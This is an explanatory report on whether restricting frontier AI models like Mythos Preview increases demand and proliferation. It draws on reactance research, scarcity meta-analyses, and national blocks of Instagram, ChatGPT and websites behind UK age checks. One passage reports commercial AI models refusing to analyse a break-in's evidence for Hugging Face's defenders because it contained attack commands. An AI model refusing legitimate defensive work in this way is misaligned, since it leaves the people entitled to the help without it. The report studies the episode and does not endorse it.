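# Does restricting access to frontier AI models raise demand for them and speed their spread?

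## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers usually sell access widely, but sometimes a developer or a government withholds a model, offers it only to chosen users, or bars whole countries from it. In April 2026, for example, the American company Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026). Critics say such restrictions make a dangerous capability spread faster than it otherwise would, because people want a model more once they cannot have it, leaks and resale become more profitable, and excluded users adopt a rival's model or build their own.

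### Ways of releasing and restricting a model

A trained model is, for practical purposes, its weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and alter it. The file is easy to copy, since the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Most well-known models are closed, meaning that the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers use the model through a website, an app or an API (a paid connection through which software sends requests to the model). If a model is open-weight, anyone may download its weights. The developer of a closed model can cut a user off at any time, but nobody can take back weights after their release, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* explains.

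Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's site, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open with training data and code included. Developers can combine several of these levels with gated access, which limits use to people whom the developer or a government has approved. When the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls this arrangement "structured access". Gating is much weaker when approved users receive the weights themselves. Solaiman points out that the developer cannot fully monitor whether they share a login or send the file to a colleague, though even imperfect gating creates some barrier.

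In a staged release, the developer gradually gives more users access or releases larger versions of the model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) argues that this gives developers time to find problems while few people can exploit them. A national block denies access based on nationality or location. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny its two newest models to all foreigners, including the company's own foreign employees. Leicht's *Cut Off* lists several reasons developers restrict access: misuse, theft of the model, distillation (training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities), scarce computing power and government pressure.

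### An older worry, and its four parts

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a philosopher's catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, gives an early and general version of the critics' worry. It describes an "attention hazard", in which drawing attention to a potent idea raises risk even when the idea is already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways of doing damage, and loud concern about viral attacks shows them where to look. Bostrom argues that clumsy suppression can have the same effect, because someone who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more work into it. Bostrom also writes that secrets have "a special allure", citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

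Inference and allure are different mechanisms, and they don't apply equally to AI. Readers can infer from a ban that there is something in a book. But the announcement of Mythos came with reports that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, so attackers hardly needed to infer its abilities from the restriction, though withholding the model may have made the reports more believable. *Spycatcher* is also a selected example, since few people remember the books that censors successfully suppressed.

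Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, states the claim most clearly for AI models. If authorities severely restrict access and offer no supervised alternative, Gomes expects use to move into informal channels, dependence on foreign cloud companies to grow, and demand to shift to providers outside Western regulation. Gomes expects less of this where governments pair restriction with monitored, subsidised access. The critics' argument combines several effects that each need separate evidence.

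Added desire means that people want the model more because it is restricted. One psychological theory of this is reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that someone has threatened or removed. *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk*, an article in the trade magazine PRmoment, applies the idea to Mythos, arguing that restricted access helped to create the scrutiny the model received from governments and banks.

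Diversion means that people who already wanted the model get it through borrowed accounts or from sellers its maker has not authorised. Trade through these sellers is called a gray market.

Leakage is the escape of weights or access through insiders, partners or theft. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, Solaiman reports. The risk grows with the number of people who have access. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at Anthropic's partner companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A rough calculation supports this. If each of 2,000 people had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. However, such a leak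 would only let outsiders use a hosted model, and the developer can shut off that access once it notices.

Substitution means that excluded people adopt a rival model or build their own. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, predicts that most foreigners cut off from American models will switch to "good enough" Chinese ones at a fraction of the price. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that a country that has seen Washington withdraw a model at will has reason not to depend on American models at all, even after a particular ban ends. Both are commentators' forecasts, written within weeks of the June order.

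Proliferation pressure here means the combined incentive to obtain a capability outside permitted channels, whether by diversion, leakage or substitution. Any added desire for the capability strengthens the incentive for all three.

### Demand that restriction creates and demand it leaves unmet

Many people may want a restricted model regardless of the restriction, so a busy gray market does not prove that restriction made the model more attractive. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using public AI tools that the employer prohibited. The survey did not measure how many of those employees would have used the tools without a ban, so it cannot show whether the ban created any of the demand.

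Frontier models add two further complications. First, computing power is short, so some buyers would go without even if nobody had safety concerns. *Release tension* reports that Anthropic set Mythos's price at five times that of its most powerful public model, that it had recently had to limit how much customers could use its chatbot, and that keeping Mythos closed let it admit customers as capacity allowed. Second, a developer tends to announce a restriction and a startling capability on the same day, and the capability alone would attract wide interest. PRmoment's argument is weak on this point because it offers no comparison with an equally capable model that went straight on sale.

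To measure how much desire a restriction itself adds, researchers need to compare two groups who hear the same things about the same product, only one of which faces the restriction. They can arrange this in a laboratory, but a real model launches only once. The next best evidence is a change in interest when a restriction begins or ends, compared with any change over the same period among people or products the restriction did not affect.

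### The break-even test

Even if restriction does create demand, it has to create a great deal before more people end up with the model. Leave aside the approved users, who have access either way. Suppose that N other people would want the model under open release, and that open release would serve them all. Under restriction the number of seekers grows by a proportion g, to N × (1 + g), and a share s of them succeed by some route. Restriction then backfires on numbers only when

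(1 + g) × s > 1.

If 20% of seekers succeed, 1 + g must exceed 5, so the number of seekers must grow more than fivefold. If 100,000 people would have used the model under open release, more than 500,000 would have to seek it. The number of seekers must more than double at a success rate of 50% and grow more than twentyfold at 5%.

When g is zero, the left side is s, which cannot exceed 1. So diversion, leakage and substitution can reduce or even eliminate what a restriction achieves, but without added desire they cannot make it worse than open release on this count. Substitution is a partial exception, because a rival that grows by serving excluded customers may later reach people who never sought the original model. But open release would also have helped rivals, by giving them weights to build on, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

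The test also depends on what the restriction is meant to achieve. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) counts a model as a substitute only if it is adequate for the specific capability in question, noting that one model might replace another for finding vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. A bank's programmers may be happy with Lo's "good enough" model. But if the restriction was meant to keep one hacking ability scarce, their switch to a model that lacks it costs the developer revenue without defeating that purpose.

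### Weights and months of delay

The share s is measured on a given day. For weights, it jumps to 1 and stays there once someone posts the file publicly, because anyone can then download it. Running the file can still require substantial hardware. Commey notes that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for it. If s is measured late enough, every leaked model will count as a complete failure of restriction, whether it leaked after a week or after three years. The more useful measure for weights is how many months restriction delayed general access.

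The same measure suits substitution, where the interval is the replication lag, meaning the time between the appearance of a restricted model and that of a comparable model anyone can use. Commey reports an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, published in July 2026, that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The Stimson Center cites researcher Nathan Lambert's range of six to nine months for open models. Short lags mean that restriction delays wider access only briefly. But the critics' claim requires that restriction shortened the lag, and short lags alone don't show this, because rivals were also racing to catch up with the openly sold models.

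In Commey's model, the wait for access ends when the first route succeeds. If each route has a constant chance of success per month and the routes are independent, their rates add. For example, if replication alone would take 12 months on average and a leak alone would take 24, the expected wait with both is 8 months. Commey also lets each actor choose how hard to try, and an actor who values access more tries harder and gets it sooner on average. A restriction that made actors want access more would therefore shorten the wait, though Commey does not make the value of access depend on the restriction. Even a rise in desire far too small to pass the break-even test could shorten the delay by a few months.

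Those months help only if defenders use them. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to put protection in place and adversaries need three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start then has an 11% chance of producing protection in time, and even an unlimited head start would not raise that chance above one in nine (11.1%).

### Which users the gate stops

A count of users does not distinguish a hospital's security team from a ransomware gang. Restrictions are meant to stop dangerous users more often than others, but the reverse may happen, because a state agency can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries and a small charity cannot. Commey's central result is that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster.

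Whether release mainly helps adversaries or defenders depends partly on how fast each group finds substitutes. If adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, then after a year 82% of adversaries and 22% of defenders are still without one, so release would mainly help adversaries. If the rates are 2 for adversaries and 0.5 for defenders, the shares are 14% and 61%, and release would mainly help defenders, unless the model is several times more useful for attack. Casual attackers are a separate group with almost no other route, so restriction holds back nearly all of what they would gain. It is therefore better to apply the break-even test to each group separately, with its own g and s.

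In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. The commercial models it turned to refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands, so the team finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. The refusals blocked defenders instead of attackers and led them to switch models, but this case does not show how often that happens. The models refused because of safeguards on a commercial service, which a model released publicly through an API would normally have too.

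### The choice of comparison

Whether a restriction looks like a success or a failure can depend on what would have happened without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. Restricted models should likewise be judged by what the restriction changes compared with leaving access open.

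Restricting a model spreads its capability more than the alternative would if (1 + g) × s > a, where g is the growth in interest, s is the share of seekers who succeed, and a is the share of the original N people who would get the capability under the alternative. Suppose, with invented figures, that interest grows by half and 20% of seekers succeed, which gives 0.3. If the alternative is open weights, a is 1, so the restriction has cut access by 70%. The alternative could also be a public API with safeguards. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-grade model, to the general public with blocks on questions about biology and cybersecurity. If 10% of people could get round such blocks, a would be 0.1 for the dangerous uses, and restricting the model would have given three times as many people access to them. Under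 the public API, everybody would also have had the ordinary uses.

With no release, there are no partners to leak access and no customer accounts to resell. Only theft from the developer and independent replication remain, so a is small, perhaps 0.05, and almost any gate looks leaky by comparison. The approved defenders would have no access either. Withholding a model reliably avoids Bostrom's attention hazard only while the developer keeps the model's existence secret, because announcing it can still draw attention.

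Commey compared four policies by computer across 2,048 combinations of assumptions: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Controlled access gave the best result in 18% of the combinations and safeguarded open weights in 44%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions and are not probabilities. The share for controlled access fell to 8% with narrower ranges and rose to 32% with wider ones. Controlled access did best where casual misuse was severe and sophisticated adversaries were slow to find substitutes.

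## Experiments on scarce and forbidden goods

If restricting a model makes people want it more, it could reach more people than an openly released one. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1960s, mostly with sweets, films and household goods, and have usually found that people want a scarce thing somewhat more. How far this applies to AI depends on how large the increase is and what conditions produce it.

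### Reactance theory and commodity theory

In 1966, the American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory, under which people feel reactance only when they lose, or stand to lose, a freedom they believed they had. According to *Don't Tread on Me*, a review of the research by Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), this requires knowing that the option exists and feeling able to take it up. Someone who never expected to use a model therefore loses no freedom when its developer withholds it. More severe threats produce stronger reactance. Brehm also expected stronger reactance when nothing else meets the same need, though few researchers have tested this.

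People can respond to a restriction by doing the forbidden thing, encouraging others to do it, or turning hostile towards whoever made the rule. They may also find the forbidden thing more attractive. If they cannot restore the freedom, they may stop feeling reactance and accept the loss. In the case of AI, a customer's anger at a developer does not by itself add to demand for its model.

Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, describe an account in which reactance is weakest when the restricted act is either very easy or impossible. This would explain why some researchers have found more reactance just before a restriction takes effect than afterwards. Schumpe and Leander also argue that people react less when they have another way to reach the same goal, which fits Gomes's expectation that restriction works better alongside supervised access. They consider the mental process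 behind reactance unsettled after more than 50 years of research. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (2025), an online experiment with 955 people, supported one proposed process over its rivals, but the experiment was about giving advice. People may instead think less of what they cannot have, which the encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory* calls "sour grapes".

Commodity theory, which the psychologist Timothy Brock published in 1968, holds that people value a commodity more the harder it is to get, even if they have not lost a freedom. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) says that a commodity must be useful to its owner, transferable from one person to another, and possible to possess. A file of model weights meets all three requirements. Access to a hosted model fits less well, because a customer can lend a login but the developer can cancel it.

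If a person sees no possible way to get a model, it doesn't count as a commodity under commodity theory, and reactance should be weak too. Both theories therefore suggest that restrictions with a few known loopholes would increase desire for a model more than restrictions nobody can get around.

### Two cookies or ten

Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975), in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, invited 146 female students to what they described as a study of consumer preferences. A glass jar on the table held either two or ten chocolate chip cookies. A second experimenter came in and either just checked the supply or swapped the jar for one he was carrying, so that ten cookies became two or two became ten. He said either that the jars had been mixed up or that he was swapping them because of how many cookies his own participants had eaten. Each student then tasted a cookie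 and rated it. The researchers excluded 12 students who refused to eat or grew suspicious.

The table gives the average answers to two of the questions. Lower numbers in the middle column mean more desire.

| Cookies in the jar | Would like to eat more (1 = very much, 9 = not at all) | Guessed price per pound |
|---|---|---|
| Ten throughout | 5.6 | 46 cents |
| Two throughout | 4.2 | 51 cents |
| Ten, then two, by accident | 3.5 | 57 cents |
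| Ten, then two, because others ate many | 2.6 | 66 cents |
| Two, then ten, by accident | 6.5 | 46 cents |
| Two, then ten, because others ate few | 7.0 | 38 cents |

Students wanted scarce cookies more than plentiful ones, and wanted them most when the supply had just fallen because other people were eating them. The scarce cookies did not taste any better to them. Cookies that became plentiful were less attractive than cookies that had been plentiful all along. Staged release of a model, with access restricted at first and opened later, might therefore leave people wanting it less than open release from the start.

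Worchel and colleagues suggest that removing cookies in front of a student made the loss of freedom explicit and so aroused reactance. They also offer a simpler explanation, that two cookies seem like fewer to someone who has just seen ten. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The researchers then repeated four of the conditions with 66 students, adding a long questionnaire to identify anyone who had guessed the study's purpose. Among the 53 who had not guessed, the averages followed the same pattern, but scarcity's effects on desire fell short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. When the other 13 were included, the scarcity effects disappeared, because those students tended to rate scarce cookies lower. Thirteen students are weak evidence, but scarcity may not increase desire among people who see it as a sales trick, and some of a developer's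 customers may see a restricted launch that way.

### Warning labels

A warning is meant to discourage people from using a product, but they can still get it. Researchers have tested two opposing predictions about how warnings affect demand. On the "forbidden fruit" view, people want the product more because the warning threatens their freedom to use it. On the "tainted fruit" view, they want it less because they believe it could harm them.

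In 1996, Brad Bushman and Angela Stack gave 360 college students short, labelled descriptions of 12 invented television films. *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption* (Bushman, 1998) reports that violent films attracted more interest with warning labels than with labels that only described the content. Interest was highest when the warning came from the US Surgeon General, the government's senior spokesperson on public health.

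Bushman's 1998 experiment used cream cheese, again with 360 students. One group saw the fat content, another saw the fat content plus a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease, and a third saw no label. Students who read the warning wanted the full-fat cheese slightly more than those who read only the fat content, though the difference was not quite significant. Bushman concluded that warning people "only made them want to eat the fatty product more". But students who read the warning did not want it more than those who saw no label. When the students chose a cheese to eat, those who had read either label picked full-fat less often than those who had read none, so their stated desire would have been a poor guide to their choices.

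How these experiments present products and labels also matters. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, showed 657 Dutch pupils the covers of real DVDs or games, with or without the usual age and content symbols. The symbols did not make the products more attractive to children aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15. Gosselt and colleagues list nine earlier experiments, seven of which found a forbidden-fruit effect for at least some participants or rating systems. Most of those seven relied on short written descriptions, and some made the label very prominent. Only one of the nine used real covers with normal-sized labels, and in that experiment the labels made music albums less attractive.

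Buyers of AI models are more like the Dutch pupils, because they can judge a model by test scores, demonstrations and experience with earlier versions as well as by the fact that it is restricted. The general public may be closer to Bushman and Stack's students, since many people first hear of a model through a headline saying it is too dangerous to release.

### How large the effect is

Lynn's 1991 meta-analysis combined the results of many studies and found a correlation of 0.12 between scarcity and perceived value, according to Barton and colleagues, who set out to update it. This means scarcity accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in how people valued the goods.

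Barton and colleagues gathered 416 effects from 131 studies. They measured each effect as the gap between people who saw a scarce product and people who saw an ordinary one, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). They averaged the effects separately for each outcome because the studies had measured different things. The average was 0.15 for attitudes to the product, 0.25 for its desirability, 0.31 for the intention to buy it and 0.71, the highest, for the belief that it was popular.

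An effect of 0.31 means that about 62% of people shown the scarce version report a stronger intention to buy than the average person shown the ordinary version. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

This result gives a rough value for g, the growth in the number of seekers in the break-even test. Suppose that intentions follow a bell curve and that people seek a model once their intention passes some threshold. If 20% would seek it under open release, a rise of 0.31 standard deviations lifts the share to about 30%, so g is about 0.5. Restriction then increases the number of people who get the model only if more than two-thirds of seekers succeed. For a model that 5% would seek, the share rises to about 9%, and more than 55% must succeed. These estimates favor the critics because they assume that everyone who says they intend to get the model tries to. A public leak of the weights would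 still raise the success rate well above what the test requires.

The type of scarcity may change the result, but the two recent meta-analyses disagree about how. For intention to buy, Barton and colleagues found effects of 0.39 when the seller limited supply, 0.34 when the offer was limited in time and 0.28 when high demand had made the product scarce. These differences could easily be due to chance. *A meta‐analysis on the effects of product scarcity* (Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, 2023) covered 335 effects from 37 articles and found an overall effect of 0.28. The effect was 0.55 for scarcity from high demand and only 0.19 for limited supply, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The teams selected different studies, and Ladeira and colleagues combined desirability, value and other outcomes that Barton and colleagues kept apart.

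A model withheld for safety is scarce because supply is limited. A waiting list caused by a shortage of computing power is closer to scarcity from high demand, because it tells people that many others want the model. If Ladeira and colleagues are right, the waiting list increases desire more than the safety restriction does. Even their effect size of 0.55 would raise the share of people seeking the model only from 20% to about 39%, and slightly more than half of those seekers would have to obtain it before restriction backfired.

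Barton and colleagues also separated products bought for pleasure from those bought for a practical purpose. Limited supply had an effect of 0.55 on the intention to buy products for pleasure and none on the intention to buy practical ones (−0.02, from only ten effects). Most customers who want a model for finding software flaws want it for work. But limited supply had an effect of 0.50 for purchases that matter a great deal to the buyer, and choosing a frontier model may well be one of those.

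### The Miami detergent ban

A legal ban on a household product is a closer parallel to an AI ban than an experiment with a jar of cookies. On 1 January 1972, Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, banned the sale, possession and use of laundry detergents containing phosphates to reduce water pollution. *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory* (Mazis, 1975) compared 76 women in Miami with 45 in Tampa, a Florida city where phosphate detergents remained legal. Interviewers visited them seven to nine weeks after the ban began. The two groups had similar incomes and education, and all the women had mainly used phosphate detergents during the previous six months.

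Miami women rated phosphate detergents higher than Tampa women did on all seven qualities that interviewers asked about, including whiteness, stain removal and gentleness. The average rating was 8.6 on an 11-point scale in Miami and 8.0 in Tampa. The difference is about 0.44 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the typical laboratory effect. Miami women were also less supportive of restricting phosphate detergents by law, averaging 2.8 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 5 (strong disagreement), compared with 2.2 in Tampa.

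The ban seems to have made women want phosphate detergents more, but Mazis had no ratings from before the ban, so Miami women may always have liked them more. Mazis also concedes that weeks of washing with a weaker product could have made the old one look better by contrast.

A comparison within Miami avoids some of these problems. One large manufacturer quickly removed phosphates from all its brands, so 23 of the women could keep buying the brand they knew. Another 44 had to switch brands because their manufacturers were slower. The women who had to switch rated their new phosphate-free detergent 7.0 on average, while the others rated theirs 7.9. The two groups rated the banned phosphate detergents almost identically. Mazis concluded that the women mainly disliked the forced substitute, and that their desire for the forbidden product had not grown much. One possible reason is that they already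 rated phosphate detergents so highly that there was little room for an increase.

If AI users react the same way, a ban could lower their opinion of whatever they have to use instead. If that is an older model from the same developer, they would have more reason to look elsewhere. But if they turned to a Chinese model only because an American one was no longer available, reactance would work against the substitution that Lo and other critics predict.

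Some Miami households smuggled detergent in from neighbouring counties or stocked up before the ban began. Mazis did not report how many did so, and made no prediction about their attitudes because they may already have liked phosphate detergents more than most people did. Smuggling diverted supply from other counties, which could happen without the ban making anyone want the detergent more. Stocking up resembles downloading open weights before a developer removes them, which users cannot do with a hosted model.

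### From household goods to AI models

Barton and colleagues count only 24 effects based on actual behaviour and 6 from field studies. Nearly all the rest concern hypothetical situations, in which people typically answered within minutes about an inexpensive product. Seeking a restricted model can take weeks and may mean breaking a contract or a law. A small increase in stated desire may not be enough to make people go to that much effort, as the choice of cream cheese suggests.

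The studies also deal mostly with goods in short supply. A restricted model is not scarce in the same way, because copying its weights uses up nothing, although running them takes computing power. Worchel and colleagues noted that most earlier experiments had limited access to messages, and that many had failed to find a scarcity effect. They suggested that limited access might increase demand less because it does not imply that the supply is running out. Barton and colleagues excluded legal bans and studied only scarcity that arises in the market.

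Differences between people may matter as much as the average effect. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory, instead of voluntary, raised reactance only among people who were already prone to it. Hobbyists who resent being told what they may run could therefore respond strongly to a ban, while a company's purchasing department hardly responds. A state intelligence agency presumably wants a hacking tool for what it does, so a ban probably adds almost nothing to its desire for one. Bans would then mainly increase the number of casual seekers, whom access restrictions stop most easily.

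The wording of a restriction also somewhat affects how people react to it. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found a correlation of 0.20 between language that threatens people's freedom and the reactance they feel. The studies measured anger and negative thoughts, so the result concerns resentment more than demand. It suggests that a developer can avoid some resentment by explaining a restriction in neutral terms.

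### Withdrawn models and models never offered

Reactance theory suggests that withdrawing a model people already use will make them want it more than if it had never been offered. Existing users know what they have lost and had every reason to expect to keep it. The cookie experiment is consistent with this. On the nine-point scale, where lower scores mean more desire, students whose supply had just fallen gave an average of 3.1, and those who had only ever seen two cookies gave 4.2. AI cases can test the prediction, because Claude Fable 5 was on public sale until its withdrawal in June 2026, whereas Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations from the start.

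Customers of a developer that has sold every new model come to expect the next one, so some may feel a loss when the developer announces a model and withholds it. The prediction is therefore safest when the comparison is with people who never expected access, such as those in a country the developer has never served.

Practical need is the harder problem in testing for reactance. A programmer who has built a product on a model must replace the model or regain access when it is withdrawn, even if the withdrawal doesn't make them want it more. A rush to unofficial sellers would therefore not show that the withdrawal had created any desire. A better test would use people who had access but seldom used the model, since they lose the freedom to use it but little of practical value. If their interest rises more than that of similar people who never had access, reactance is a likely cause.

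Timing could also help distinguish reactance from practical need. According to the account Schumpe and Leander describe, reactance should be strongest just before the cut-off and fade if users come to see access as impossible. Practical need would last until users found a replacement.

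## Blocked websites and Italy's ChatGPT ban

When a government blocks a website, researchers can see what its users do next, whereas most scarcity experiments recorded only what people said they wanted. The service keeps running abroad, so people can often still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes users appear to be elsewhere. Researchers use interest in VPNs as a rough measure of demand for blocked services, but VPN use can also rise without a new block. In *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022) found that more people in China got around censorship during the pandemic.

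### China's block of Instagram

On 29 September 2014, three days after sit-in protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram in mainland China. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) cites this episode, studied by Hobbs and Roberts (2018), as evidence that a block can lead people to read more, much like a "forbidden fruit effect".

Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October 2014 that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone still posting from there after China blocked Instagram must have been bypassing the block. The sample contained an average of 6,368 users a day before the block and 3,376 afterwards, or 53% as many.

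That ratio directly estimates (1 + g) × s in the break-even test, without separate measurements of the growth in interest and the success rate. It is well below 1, even though VPNs were cheap and the government did not punish people for using them. The block therefore reduced the use of Instagram itself. The users who stayed had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, which suggests that they were keeping up a habit. People who tag their location may also be keener on Instagram than most users, in which case the true ratio was lower.

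Other blocked services did gain users. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. New Twitter accounts in mainland China jumped by more than 600% in a day, though China had blocked Twitter since 2009. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people get a tool to keep up an old habit and then find that it also gives them access to everything else that is blocked. The Hong Kong protests are a less likely cause, because the jump came on the day of the new block and did not occur in Hong Kong. Almost 80% of the accounts that the new users first followed belonged to entertainers or sports figures.

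Some of this effect lasted. Hobbs and Roberts looked at who discussed the death of the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo on Twitter in July 2017. About three times as many of these people had joined in the week after the Instagram block as in a normal week. Sign-ups that week had been about six times the usual number, so each newcomer was about half as likely to join the discussion as someone who had signed up in a normal week.

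The break-even test misses gateway effects because it counts users of only one product. If a ban on one AI model led people to unofficial sellers, they might buy access to other restricted models there too. Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace and punishment is unlikely. They suggest that China's years of slowing Google down, before blocking it completely in 2014, may have weaned users off it.

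### Free access for students in Beijing

In November 2015 Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities. They set aside 331 who already used a tool to bypass censorship and divided the rest at random. They gave 963 students a free 18-month subscription to such a tool, which normally cost $25 a month. They also encouraged 650 of these students to read foreign news, with two months of newsletters followed by two months of quizzes that paid $2.50 for answers students could find on the Chinese-language front page of the *New York Times*. The tool's server logged the foreign websites that students visited.

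Only 55% of the students who received access without encouragement activated the tool for bypassing censorship. When Chen and Yang gave some students a free subscription to a Chinese video service in the same way, 86% activated it within a week, so missed messages probably don't explain the low figure. About a quarter of the students who activated the anti-censorship tool then made little use of it. Fewer than 5% of the active users regularly read foreign news, or about 2% of everyone offered access without encouragement.

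Active users among the students spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. But the students had little interest in foreign news. The quizzes changed this, though the newsletters did not. Encouraged students kept reading the *New York Times* after the payments stopped, and about 23% of these newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the free subscription ended.

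The two Chinese studies differ mainly because the Instagram block interrupted a habit, while the Beijing experiment offered most students newspapers they had never read. Yang said in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) that growing up with a blocked internet could itself lead people to have little demand for foreign information. According to an Open Technology Fund article on the Instagram block, the users could have installed a VPN earlier but did so only when they lost a site they were used to.

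The cases also differ in ways other than habit. Chen and Yang's random groups left out students who wanted uncensored access enough to have already bought it, and foreign news may appeal to fewer people than friends' photographs do.

Both results fit the prediction that people make more effort to get an AI model that was withdrawn than one that was never offered. Habit can explain this without reactance. The encouraged students' later purchases also suggest that people learn a product's value by using it, so more people may seek a model that was briefly on sale than one its developer never released.

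One episode in the Beijing experiment comes closer to showing that blocking a website makes people want it more. In April 2016 China blocked *The Economist* after it criticised the country's leaders. Some students who realised this then spent significantly more time on the magazine's website. These students already had a tool that reached blocked sites, so Chen and Yang could observe the increase, and the extra reading was not an effort to restore lost access. The students may have found the magazine more attractive because it was forbidden, or inferred that it had printed something worth reading. They may also have been unusually interested in politics to begin with.

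### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, citing privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to those concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses data from other EU countries to estimate how much interest Italians would have shown in VPNs without the ban.

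On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points above that estimate on a 100-point index. The gap faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the working week. The index measures relative interest, not the number of Italians searching. Use of Tor, a free network for anonymous browsing, changed much less. About 9% more people used a kind of Tor connection that is harder to block, and the number using the standard kind hardly changed.

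Kreitmeir and Raschky think the searches declined because people soon regained access to ChatGPT. But people who gave up would also have stopped searching, and there were no daily figures on VPN use to show which happened.

The programmers' output is a less direct measure of demand. If many of them had relied on ChatGPT, they should have produced less without it. The 2023 paper compared about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release of finished software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a typical 2.4%, in the first two working days after the ban. The paper reported this as a fall in output of around 50%. Broader measures of these users' output showed no significant change, and neither did the output of other users.

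The 50% drop does not appear in the version that replaced the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It added Spain to the comparison, covered more than 36,000 GitHub users, and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record some output on the first two working days of the ban, but the effect then shrank. Experienced programmers did slightly worse on routine tasks such as resolving reported problems.

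Italian programmers may have kept up their output by getting around the ban or by using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool that the ban did not cover. ChatGPT may also have given them little help. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices lost time to its mistakes because they were poorly equipped to spot them. People who depend heavily on a more capable model would have more to lose, so a ban on a current model may affect output more than the 2023 ban, which had a small effect.

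The Italian ban therefore caused a sharp rise in searches that lasted about four working days, but there is no evidence that more people wanted ChatGPT than before. The case can't show much about substitution, because few people had reason to switch tools permanently over a four-week ban. The block was also national, so people in Italy could use a VPN to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI still offered in most other countries. A VPN would not have given anyone access to a gated model such as Mythos Preview.

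### Age checks and VPN use

Age-verification laws make it possible to track demand for longer after a restriction. Since 25 July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required websites that carry pornography and some other harmful material to check that users are adults. The Independent reported that about 650,000 people a day used VPNs in the UK before that date and more than 1.4 million in mid-August. The number fell to around 1 million by the end of September, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Monitoring UK VPN Use Due to Circumvention of Online Safety Act* (2025), and to 900,000 by November, according to BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026). About two-thirds of the increase had gone by then, but use was still 38% higher than before the checks became mandatory.

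These numbers are modelled estimates that the communications regulator Ofcom bought from the data company Apptopia, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*. VPN companies published much larger increases. TechRadar's *VPN demand skyrockets in the UK as age verification checks are enforced* (2025) reported that Proton VPN's hourly sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%. A burst of sign-ups at one company is consistent with a doubling of daily users nationwide, but it greatly overstates the change in overall use.

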